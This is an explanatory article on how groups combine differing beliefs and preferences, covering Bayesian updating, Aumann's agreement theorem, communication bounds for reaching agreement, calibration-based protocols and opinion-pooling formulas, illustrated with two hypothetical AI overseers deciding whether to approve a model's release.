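# Combining beliefs and combining preferences: how groups of agents reach decisions, and what AI overseers can share

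## Disagreement about facts and disagreement about aims

Groups often have to choose one course of action while their members disagree. A hiring committee can pick only one candidate, and a government regulator and an independent laboratory may both have a say in whether a company releases a new AI system. Economists and philosophers who study such groups distinguish two sources of disagreement. Members may hold different beliefs about the facts, such as whether the AI system is dangerous. They may also have different preferences, so that they would rank the outcomes differently even if they agreed on every fact.

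Both problems go back at least to Nicolas de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the essay's famous result about each. His jury theorem concerns questions of fact, which have a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If jurors judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one juror. The same reasoning applies to a panel of experts judging whether a technology is safe. His voting paradox concerns preferences, where there is no right answer to find, only conflicting rankings. Majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even though no individual voter's preferences are circular.

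Information aggregation combines the evidence or beliefs of several agents into one estimate, while preference aggregation combines their differing preferences into one choice or ranking. *Collective Information* (Endriss, 2020) uses "information" more broadly, counting voters' preferences as well as restaurant reviews and crowdsourced data labels, and looks for principles that cover them all. One approach it lists treats individual reports as "noisy copies of some underlying ground truth". This suits test results well, but it suits a ranking of election candidates only if there is a true ranking for the voters to perceive.

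The American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar distinction in the 1940s, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. In one of his examples, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a union and a company argue over wages. They may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company earns, and evidence can settle such questions. But the union also wants higher wages and the company does not. Stevenson held that if they came to agree on all the facts but still had different aims, the issue between them would remain open. In another of his examples, a boy agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway.

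### Probabilities, utilities and evidence

In the formal models, a belief is the probability an agent assigns to a statement about the world, and a preference is the agent's ranking of outcomes. Where the strength of a preference matters, a utility function represents it by giving each outcome a number. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A rational agent in these models takes the action with the highest expected utility.

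A signal is a piece of evidence that one agent sees, such as a test result. The agent's probability before taking the signal into account is its prior; the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. (A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4.) In the form that Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, teach to students at MIT, the rule reads:

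posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the statement is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the statement is false. Orloff and Bloom's first example is a disease that 0.5% of people have, with a test that comes out positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. The ratio for a positive result is about 50, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by that much. The posterior odds are still only about 1 to 4, because the disease is so rare. With two signals, the agent multiplies the odds by both ratios, provided that the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, either among the sick or among the healthy.

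Agents have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a laboratory sends a test result to two regulators in separate private letters, both know the result, but it is not common knowledge because neither knows that the other knows it. If the laboratory reads the result aloud at a meeting with both of them in the room, it becomes common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis of the notion in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. *Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann, 2016; first published in 1976) uses it in a theorem on when two people's beliefs must coincide.

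Expected utility is calculated from both probabilities and utilities, but another agent's report bears on them in different ways. A belief is accurate or inaccurate depending on how the world is. If a second laboratory finds a fault in an AI system, the first has a reason to revise its own probability, because the fault is evidence about the same system. Preferences in these models have no such shared standard. If the second laboratory reports that it strongly dislikes delays, the first learns something about the second and can better predict what it will do, but has no reason to start disliking delays itself.

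The models hold utilities fixed while the evidence changes, and some philosophers would not accept this as a full account of human aims. G. E. Moore held that moral judgments are beliefs about a special kind of property. If he was right, some of what an economist records as preference would have a right answer. Stevenson rejected Moore's view, though he too thought that people could usefully change each other's aims by discussion.

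### Two overseers and one AI model

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of disagreement mix. An overseer is any body that tests, audits or regulates AI systems, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator. Overseers A and B must each judge whether a new AI model is dangerous, and both start with a probability of 0.2 that it is. Each runs its own test, which comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. The two test results are independent of each other, given whether the model is dangerous.

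The overseers want different things. Blocking the release is worth 0 to both. Releasing a safe model is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and releasing a dangerous one costs A 9 and costs B 2. Write p for the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected utility of release is then:

- for A: 1 × (1 − p) − 9 × p = 1 − 10p, which is above zero as long as p is below 0.1
- for B: 3 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 3 − 5p, which is above zero as long as p is below 0.6

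Overseer A opposes releasing the model if the probability of serious harm is above 0.1, and overseer B opposes it above 0.6. Each overseer's release threshold equals its gain from a safe release divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from a dangerous one. Multiplying all of A's utilities by a hundred would leave its threshold at 0.1, because only the proportions among an overseer's own utilities affect its choice. B's utility of 3 for a safe release, compared with A's 1, therefore does not mean that B cares three times as much about a safe release.

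A positive test result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a negative result has a ratio of 1/4. An overseer that starts with odds of 1 to 4 moves to even odds, a probability of 0.5, after one positive result, or to odds of 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06, after one negative result. An overseer that learns both results multiplies its odds by the ratio for each.

| A's test | B's test | How often | A, on its own test | B, on its own test | After sharing |
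|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 16% | 0.5, opposes release | 0.5, accepts | 0.8, both oppose |
| positive | negative | 16% | 0.5, opposes | 0.06, accepts | 0.2, A opposes, B accepts |
| negative | positive | 16% | 0.06, accepts | 0.5, accepts | 0.2, A opposes, B accepts |
| negative | negative | 52% | 0.06, accepts | 0.06, accepts | 0.015, both accept |

With two negatives, the pooled probability is about 0.015, far below both thresholds, and the overseers agreed before they shared anything.

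When both tests are positive, sharing evidence removes the overseers' disagreement, even though their probabilities were already equal and their aims don't change. Before sharing, each overseer assigns a probability of 0.5, which is above A's threshold and below B's, so they disagree. Each 0.5 rests on a different test, though, and the two tests together justify 0.8, which is above B's threshold too. An observer who saw only the matching probabilities might wrongly conclude that the overseers differed only in their aims and that discussing the evidence further was pointless.

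With one positive and one negative result, the ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel and both overseers are back at 0.2. (The ratios nearly cancel in an illustrative medical example from Orloff and Bloom. Certain eye problems multiply the odds of a rare genetic disease by 10, and the absence of a wrist symptom divides them by 9, so a patient with the eye problems but not the wrist symptom is almost back at the prior.) At 0.2, A opposes release and B accepts it. They have the same evidence and the same belief, so they have nothing left to tell each other about the model that would resolve the disagreement. The tests split this way 32% of the time. New evidence might still bring the overseers to agree, but only if it is strong enough. A third test of the same quality would do so if it were negative, but a positive result would take both to 0.5, where they would still disagree.

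In the third row of the table, A's test is negative and B's is positive. Both overseers would accept the release on their own evidence, but they disagree once they share it. Over all four rows, they disagree 32% of the time both before and after sharing, so sharing does not reduce disagreement in this example. It does improve each overseer's decisions, judged by that overseer's own aims. If A decided alone with only its own test, it would release after a negative result, for an expected utility of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. With both results, it would release only after two negatives, and its expected utility would rise to 0.44. If B decided alone with only its own test, it would release whatever the result, for an expected utility of 2.0. With both results, it would block after two positives, and its expected utility would rise to 2.16.

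The result depends heavily on whether the tests are independent. If B had just rerun A's test, so that the second result always matched the first, two positives would have a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 16, the pooled probability would stay at 0.5, and the overseers would still disagree.

The published model closest to this example is in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001). Its committee has two members, each with private and independent evidence, who weigh the two possible errors (accepting a false hypothesis and rejecting a true one) differently. The members agree when the evidence is strong enough in either direction. For combinations of evidence in between, one member would accept and the other reject. Li and colleagues call these combinations the disagreement zone, and the overseers' mixed result falls in it. The table also assumes that A and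 B report their tests honestly. This is a large assumption, because Li and colleagues prove that committee members whose interests conflict have reason to distort what they report. A follow-up paper, *Communication and Information Aggregation in Committees* (Celik and Severinov, 2022), found that such a committee makes its worst mistakes when the members see opposite signals, each of which confirms its holder's existing bias. For the overseers, that would be the second row, where cautious A has the positive test and permissive B the negative one.

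### Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart

The example gives the overseers' utilities. In practice, an outsider mostly sees what an overseer recommends, and quite different mixtures of belief and preference can produce the same recommendation. In the model of Li and colleagues, a member's choices depend on a single ratio that combines its prior with its losses from errors, so changing the prior can have exactly the same effect as changing the losses.

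Suppose a third overseer, C, has B's utilities and therefore B's threshold of 0.6, but starts with a probability of about 0.77 that the model is dangerous. After one negative test, C's probability falls to about 0.46 and C accepts release. After one positive test, C opposes it. When C sees both tests, it accepts release only if both are negative. A makes the same choice in every case, so nobody could tell A from C by their recommendations, even though A greatly fears harm, while C is relaxed about harm but pessimistic about AI models. Stevenson made a related observation about a chess expert who plays a weak opening against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong, or may know it is weak and play it out of charity.

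The difference affects how one would respond to each overseer. An argument about how often AI models turn out to be dangerous addresses C's reason for caution, but A could still oppose release at any probability of danger above 0.1. To find out which overseer it is dealing with, an outsider would have to ask for the probability and the threshold separately, and would need some reason to trust the answers.

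Utilities can also depend on beliefs. In the example, A's loss of 9 from releasing a dangerous model reflects only its aims. A real overseer might arrive at such a figure because it expects criminals to copy the model within days, while another expects the developer to withdraw it in time. Evidence could change these factual expectations, and with them the thresholds. How much of a disagreement counts as one about aims therefore depends on how finely the outcomes are described. It seems wise to ask what a threshold is based on before treating it as fixed.

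Suppose B and C share a mixed pair of tests. They now have the same evidence as well as the same utilities, but B's probability is 0.2 and C's is 0.77, so they disagree about release. Their dispute is entirely about facts, yet sharing test results has not resolved it, because it comes from their different priors. The common prior assumption rules out such cases. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* traces this assumption to what economists call the Harsanyi doctrine, which holds that people without any information would all assign the same probabilities, so any later difference must come from differences in what they have learned.

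Whether it is reasonable to assume a common prior is disputed. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, pointed out that the standard theory of expected utility derives both probabilities and utilities separately for each person, and asked why economists had accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities. The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* concedes that arguments for making entire priors the same are hard to find. Without the assumption, the last column of the table would need two probabilities in every row, one for A and one for B.

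## How exchanged information makes beliefs converge

Suppose for now that two people do have a common prior. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal, even if the two have quite different evidence and neither shows it to the other. He published the theorem "with some diffidence", because the proof is trivial once the definitions are in place. But the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the paper as students in 1977, they could not believe it or work it out, and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow.

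### Nine states and four announcements

A small example shows what the theorem requires. The world is in one of nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the state is 3 or 4. Alice's evidence tells her only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the state. Bob's evidence tells him only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each knows how the other's evidence groups the states. The true state is 1, so Alice knows that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives a probability of 1/3 that it is 3 or 4. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and gives a probability of 1/2.

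Before they speak, Alice and Bob can each work out the other's posterior probability, but they still disagree. Bob sees {1, 2, 3, 4} in states 1, 2 and 3, so Alice knows that his probability is 1/2. Bob can't tell whether Alice has seen {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but he knows that her probability is 1/3 because it would be the same in both cases.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the posteriors are not common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the state could be 4. Alice would then have seen {4, 5, 6}, and would think it possible that Bob had seen {5, 6, 7, 8} and given the event probability zero. Bob therefore doesn't know that Alice knows his probability. Aumann made the same point with a four-state example.

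They then take turns announcing their probabilities. Under Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's rule, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different probability. Each knows the other is doing this, so they can keep a public list of the remaining states.

| Announcement | States it rules out | States left on the public list |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
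| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Both Alice and Bob could have predicted her opening 1/3 and his 1/2, so neither learns anything about the state from them. But the announcements change what each knows about the other's knowledge. Bob's 1/2 rules out states 5 and 6, so if Alice had seen {4, 5, 6}, she would now be certain that the state was 4. When she instead repeats 1/3, Bob can discard state 4, and his probability falls to 1/3.

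### Why the posteriors must meet

The proof uses M, the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the two.

Each of Alice's groups lies either entirely inside M or entirely outside it. If M contained only part of a group, Alice could not tell the states in that part from the rest of the group, so if the true state were in that part, she would not know that it was in M. The same is true of Bob's groups.

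If it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is q, then it is q in every one of her groups inside M. The event makes up a share q of the probability of each group, and so a share q of the probability of M as a whole:

P(event and M) = q × P(M)

If Bob's posterior is r, adding up his groups gives P(event and M) = r × P(M), so q = r. This step needs a common prior because P has to be the same in both equations. In the example, M contains all nine states before anyone speaks, and Bob's posterior varies within it. By the end, M is {1, 2, 3} and both posteriors are 1/3.

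Aumann's theorem assumes that posteriors are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that people can reach this point by repeatedly announcing their posteriors to each other. If the number of states is finite, announcements can shorten the public list of possible states only finitely many times. Once no further announcement would shorten it, the posteriors are common knowledge and the theorem applies.

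The exchange that leads to agreement can look odd. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two agents can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Their 2023 paper proved that almost any finite sequence of opinions could come from two rational people. The only restriction is that when one of them announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. One of their examples is the sequence 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Someone who sees only the transcript therefore can't infer from stubbornness that either person is irrational, or from early agreement that the two have nothing left to learn.

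A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann illustrated this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely at the start. If one person tosses it once and gets heads, her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If another person tosses it once and gets tails, his is 1/3. If they know that each had one toss, they can work out each other's results from these probabilities, and both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses also give 2/3, and one head in four gives 1/3. A person who doesn't know how many tosses the other had may reasonably give more weight to her own. By the theorem, further rounds of announcing their probabilities will still bring them to agree, though showing each other the tosses would be much quicker.

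### How many messages agreement takes

Sharing all the evidence isn't always practical. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of Alice, an expert on economic history, and Bob, an expert on current monetary policy, who want to estimate next year's unemployment rate. Telling each other everything they have learned would take years.

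In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that they can get by with far less. As Frongillo and colleagues restate the result, two honest Bayesians with a common prior can bring their estimates to within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging a number of bits of the order of

1/(δε²)

Halving the permitted gap quadruples this bound, and halving the permitted chance of failure doubles it. The bound doesn't depend on how much evidence each person holds.

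One of Aaronson's procedures uses only three possible messages. Alice and Bob imagine a listener, Charlie, who hears the whole conversation and has no evidence of his own. On her turn, Alice compares her estimate with Charlie's and sends "high", "low" or "medium", where "medium" means the two are close. Bob does the same on his turn. Frongillo and colleagues prove a generalised version of the result by tracking Charlie's expected error. While Alice's and Bob's estimates are noticeably apart, each round of messages reduces this error by at least a minimum amount. The error is limited at the start and can't fall below zero, so the estimates can't stay noticeably apart for many rounds.

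Two probabilities can be numerically close and still lead to different decisions. If Alice gives a catastrophe a probability of one in ten billion and Bob gives it one in a hundred, their estimates differ by less than 0.01, but a regulator that tolerates a risk of one in a thousand would act differently on each. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extended Aaronson's result to other measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which those two estimates are far apart.

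The bound also counts only messages, but each person must still compute the correct posterior after each one, which can be very hard. Aaronson gave a method that repeatedly calls a procedure for computing posteriors, but according to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), the number of calls grows faster than exponentially as ε shrinks.

### Agreement without accuracy

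Suppose that Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and the question is whether their two bits differ. Alice gives this a probability of 1/2 whichever bit she has, and so does Bob. They agree from the start, and they could go on announcing 1/2 forever without either learning anything. If they told each other their bits, both would know the answer.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) noted that agents may settle on a different posterior from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence directly. They described such cases as rare, because with probability 1 their process reaches the shared-evidence answer in one step. A small change to the two-bit example suggests why. If Bob's coin lands on 1 with probability 0.51, Alice will announce 0.51 when she has a 0 and 0.49 when she has a 1, so Bob can infer her bit. This works only if people announce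 exact numbers and the listener can interpret them. If Alice rounds to the nearest tenth, she says 0.5 in both cases and Bob can't tell which bit she has.

Frongillo and colleagues look for a condition that would rule out the problem even for approximate agreement. They call two signals substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. They measure a signal's worth by how much it reduces a forecast's expected squared error, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The table applies this measure to the two overseers' tests from the earlier example and to some pairs of fair bits.

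| Question and evidence | Error with no signal | Error with one signal | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous? Two independent tests | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Is the model dangerous? One test and an exact rerun | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Do two fair bits differ? | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Are two fair bits both 1? | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0 |

The overseers' independent tests are substitutes, since one test lowers the error by 0.042 and adding the other lowers it by only a further 0.033. A rerun is an extreme case because it tells anyone who has seen the original nothing new. Pieces of information can also be complements. When the question is whether two bits differ, knowing one bit doesn't help, but knowing both gives the answer.

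The full condition, which Frongillo and colleagues call rectangle substitutes, is stricter than the version in the table. Alice's signal must be worth no more to someone who has Bob's than to someone who doesn't, and this must stay true after any messages have narrowed down what the two might have seen. When the condition holds, any conversation that brings Alice and Bob close to agreement also brings both close to the estimate they would make with all the evidence. This is because, if they nearly agree, Bob can already roughly guess Alice's estimate, so hearing it would teach him little. The rest of her signal barely affects her own estimate, and since the signals are substitutes, it can't be worth more to Bob.

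The guarantee is loose, however. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates, the average squared distance from the full-evidence estimate is at most 10 × ε^(1/3). For this formula to guarantee a typical error of 0.1, Alice and Bob must agree to within about 0.00006. The condition also isn't necessary. The bits in the last row of the table are complements, but Alice says 1/2 if her bit is 1 and 0 if it is 0, so Bob learns her bit and a short conversation settles the question anyway.

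The condition also makes agreement last. Once Alice's and Bob's beliefs are close, they stay fairly close, so the two can safely stop talking. Without the condition, they can nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly be far apart.

### When priors differ

All the results so far assume that agents announce their beliefs honestly and share a common prior. People with conflicting aims may not be honest, and Aumann himself had doubts about the common prior. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities, which could be taken as evidence against the assumption. He didn't think this evidence conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning, such as the biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Tversky suggested to him that people may also ignore information they find unpleasant.

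Overseers B and C from the earlier example have priors of 0.2 and 0.77. Suppose that C gets a negative test and announces its new probability, 0.46. If B knows C's prior, it can work out that the test was negative and lower its own probability, though the two probabilities will still differ. If B wrongly assumes that C also started at 0.2, it is likely to mistake the negative test for a positive one, because an overseer with that prior would announce 0.5 after a positive test, which is very close to 0.46. When overseers exchange probabilities without the evidence behind them, it would help to state their priors too.

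People may also start with the same probability of danger but interpret the evidence differently. Suppose B and another overseer, D, both start at 0.2 and see the same positive test result. B thinks the test comes out positive for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so B moves to 0.5. D thinks the figures are 60% and 40%, so D moves only to about 0.27. In Aumann's framework this too is a difference in priors, because a full description of a state of the world includes how each person gets information. A common prior therefore requires people to agree on how reliable every test is and how the tests relate to each other, as well as on the starting estimate.

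The economist Robin Hanson has answered the objection by asking where priors come from. Suppose two analysts have different priors because one inherited a gloomy temperament and the other a cheerful one, and both accept that this inheritance had nothing to do with how dangerous AI models are. Each could just as easily have had the other's prior, so neither has a good reason to favour their own. Hanson argues that rational people can keep different priors only if they also disagree about how those priors arose, for example because each thinks their own came from a more reliable process.

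This makes some stubborn disagreements look less reasonable, and it gives the parties something else to investigate. If C's pessimism comes from years of watching software fail, B and C can ask how relevant that experience is to AI models. But the argument brings people to the same prior only if they agree enough about where priors come from, and someone who rejects the common prior assumption can ask why people should agree about that. An approximate version of the theorem does hold without identical priors. Ziv Hellman showed that if two priors are close, in a suitable sense, then posteriors that are common knowledge must be close as well.

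When two people share a common prior, agreeing to a bet can also reveal information that makes one of them no longer want it. Before Alice and Bob speak in the nine-state example, Bob would pay 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if the state is 3 or 4, since he values it at 0.50. Alice would sell it at that price, since she values it at 0.33. Suppose Bob accepts the price and Alice then has a chance to withdraw. His acceptance reveals that the state is between 1 and 4. In state 4, Alice would now know that the ticket pays 1 and would keep it. If she confirms the sale, Bob learns that the state isn't 4, his valuation drops to 0.33, and he no longer wants the ticket.

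Two people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that each expects to profit from a bet against the other. The proof is much like Aumann's. Averaged over M, one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss, so the two sides' average gains can't both be positive. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 extends the idea to markets. If rational traders had no reason to trade before receiving private information, that information alone doesn't give them one. People do trade for other reasons, such as needing cash or wanting insurance. But if two people understand each other's positions completely and still want to bet, they probably have different priors or doubt each other's reasoning.

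### Calibration in place of a common prior

Collina and colleagues replace the common prior with a condition that one can check against a record. In their example, a doctor and a machine-learning model predict outcomes for a series of patients. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter in a database, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the doctor and the model take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other. Once the outcome is known, they move on to the next patient.

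A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number. Collina and colleagues require a somewhat stronger property, conversation calibration. For example, the condition must turn out to be present in 30% of the patients for whom the doctor has just said 50% and the model replies 30%. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

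This is enough to force agreement. In the case just described, the doctor's 50% has an average squared error of 0.25 and the model's 30% has one of 0.21. The improvement, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Every round in which many conversations continue with a gap larger than ε therefore reduces the overall error, and the error can't fall below zero. After enough patients, the two agree within

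2/(ε²δ)

rounds in all but a share δ of cases, and longer conversations bring larger gains in accuracy. Bayesians with a correct common prior satisfy the condition automatically, so the result covers Aaronson's setting as a special case.

Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any existing predictor conversation-calibrated, so the model can meet this condition. The doctor must still be assumed to meet it, but that is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the worst-case bounds are 2,000 rounds per patient and on the order of a billion patients, though real conversations could be far shorter. A more basic limitation is that calibration needs many similar cases with known outcomes. Hospitals have them, but overseers who must judge whether a new AI model could cause a catastrophe have very few, so they still face the question of priors.

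In another version of the protocol, the doctor and the model exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, and stop when each rates the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own. This takes at most about 1/(εδ) rounds, but both must evaluate treatments with the same utility function, the doctor's. Overseers A and B would not meet this requirement because their release thresholds differ.

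The 2024 protocols make predictions more accurate, but the final prediction may not use everything the two parties know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the final predictions with those of the best rule, from a chosen class, that could be applied to both parties' data together. Its main requirement, called a weak-learning condition, is that whenever a rule using all the data beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's data must also beat the constant guess, if only slightly. Predicting whether two bits differ fails this condition when each party holds one bit, because neither bit is useful alone. The condition is strictly weaker than the substitutes condition of Frongillo and colleagues.

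Linear rules, which add up the data with fixed weights, satisfy the weak-learning condition. For these, Collina and colleagues give an efficient protocol in which the parties exchange only predictions, yet their average error over many cases approaches that of the best linear rule on the combined data. Within every set of cases that share the same latest pair of predictions, each party must predict as well as the best rule available on its own data, which is a stronger requirement than calibration. The result also applies to Bayesians with a correct common prior, who will end up at least as accurate as the best linear rule, whatever the pattern of their evidence. The two-bit example is consistent with this, since no linear rule can do better than 1/2 there.

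The exchange has to go back and forth. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the best rule for each party and the best rule for the combined data are all linear, yet no formula applied to the two parties' initial predictions can match the combined rule. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies agents that each pass on a prediction only once and can't reply. In one example, two agents try to predict the sum of two numbers. The first agent sees a number that is unrelated to the sum when taken alone, so it passes on a constant guess. The second agent sees only that guess and the other number, so it can't predict the sum exactly. If the agents spoke in the opposite order, the last one could predict the sum perfectly.

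Long chains can overcome this if every piece of data keeps reappearing along the way. In a chain of D agents where any M consecutive agents together see all the data, the last agent's error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most the order of M/√D. But Kearns and colleagues prove that when a hub collects one prediction from each of many separate agents, its error can, in the worst case, stay above a fixed level even if the agents together hold everything needed for a perfect prediction. In their experiments on two real datasets, agents that drew on larger parts of the network often predicted better, so a hub may still work reasonably well in practice.

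## Combining opinions when the evidence stays private

The conversations described so far need people who can keep replying to each other, but often a group gets only one report from each member. An overseer may have to keep its tests secret, or a committee may have a single afternoon to advise a minister. Someone then has to combine the members' probabilities into one without seeing the evidence behind them. Statisticians call this opinion pooling. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the three main families of formulas for it.

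### Three pooling formulas

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If n members report the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the group's probability is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Geometric pooling averages by multiplying. For a yes-or-no question it is easiest to write with odds. If the members' odds are o₁ to oₙ and everyone has equal weight, the group's odds are

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

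Multiplicative pooling takes no root. It multiplies the members' odds and then divides by the prior odds they share, o₀, as many times as there are extra members:

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀^(n−1)

Each member's odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of that member's evidence. The product of n reports therefore contains each likelihood ratio once, as it should, but the prior n times. The division removes the extra copies of the prior.

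Overseers A and B from the earlier example both start with a probability of 0.2 that the AI model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. Each runs an independent test, which multiplies the odds by 4 if positive and by 1/4 if negative. If both tests are positive and each overseer reports only its new probability, 0.5, the linear and geometric averages are both 0.5. Multiplicative pooling gives odds of 1 × 1 ÷ (1/4) = 4, or a probability of 0.8, the same as if the overseers had shared their test results.

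| Reports from A and B | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.015 |

The multiplicative column matches full sharing in every row. Geometric pooling matches full sharing in the middle row only because the two tests happen to cancel. B's release threshold is 0.6, so if B relied on either average, it would accept release after two positive tests, even though the evidence justifies opposing release.

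Some philosophers recommend multiplying the odds without correcting for the prior, a rule called "upco" ("updating on the credences of others"). For A and B this gives 1 × 1 = 1, a probability of 0.5, as if the second positive test had no effect. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) points out that the rule is right for independent evidence only if the shared prior is 1/2. With any other prior, it counts the prior twice.

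### Counting evidence twice

If B had only rerun A's test, both overseers would again report 0.5, but the correct combined probability would now be 0.5, while multiplicative pooling would still give 0.8. The reports are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the reports and the prior can be right in both.

Unanimity preservation requires a group to adopt any probability that all its members report. Dietrich and List argue that this requirement holds only when everyone has the same information. If several climate experts each reach 0.9 from a much lower prior, and each has different private evidence, the group's probability should be above 0.9.

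Evidence that everyone has seen can also cause double counting. Suppose A and B have each seen a separate positive test, and the developer then publishes the result of a third independent test, which is negative. Both overseers move from 0.5 to 0.2. If they pool these reports with the original prior, they get odds of 1/4 × 1/4 ÷ 1/4 = 1/4, a probability of 0.2. But two positive tests and one negative justify 0.5. The formula has counted the published test twice, once in each report. The overseers can correct this by including the published test in the shared prior, which lowers the prior odds to 1/16. The pooled odds are then 1/4 × 1/4 ÷ 1/16 = 1, a probability of 0.5. The overseers therefore need to know everything their reports have in common to use multiplicative pooling correctly.

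Real cases often fall between complete independence and complete overlap. Suppose B's test is equally likely to have been independent or a rerun, and nobody knows which. Two positives then have a probability of 0.72 if the model is dangerous and 0.12 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 6, which puts the probability of danger at 0.6, exactly B's threshold. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for one disease. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the tests as independent will update too far. Correcting for this requires knowing how the tests are statistically related, and patients and doctors often lack the data.

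In principle, a group can handle any kind of overlap by treating the reports as evidence and applying Bayes' rule to them, as in the calculation that gave 0.6. Dietrich and List call this supra-Bayesian pooling. It requires the probability of every possible combination of reports, both if the model is dangerous and if it is safe, and they doubt that groups could find these probabilities or agree on them. Overseers could at least tell each other which tests, datasets and outside reports they relied on, often without revealing the results.

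### Pooling before or after an update

Some formulas also give different results depending on whether a group pools its opinions before or after it learns something new. For example, overseers B and C have priors of 0.2 and 0.77, and the developer publishes a positive test that multiplies the odds by 4. If B and C update separately, they move to 0.5 and 0.93, which average to 0.72. If they average their priors first and then update, they get 0.79. Geometric pooling gives 0.785 in either order.

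Unlike linear pooling, geometric pooling commutes with Bayesian updating, which means the group reaches the same opinion whether its members update on the evidence before or after pooling their opinions. Dietrich and List warn that when a formula doesn't commute, someone who holds relevant evidence can influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) write in *Social Epistemology* that geometric pooling is the only suitably well-behaved formula that guarantees a group will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

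One can also see the mismatch as favouring 0.79. Before the test, C put the probability of a positive result at 0.66 and B put it at 0.32. Applying Bayes' rule to the average of their opinions shifts weight towards whoever predicted the result better, so C ends up with about two thirds of the weight. If B and C average only after updating, they keep equal weights even though B predicted the result less well. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that the requirement that pooling and updating commute is not appealing when experts start from different priors, and proposes a weaker requirement that linear pooling can meet.

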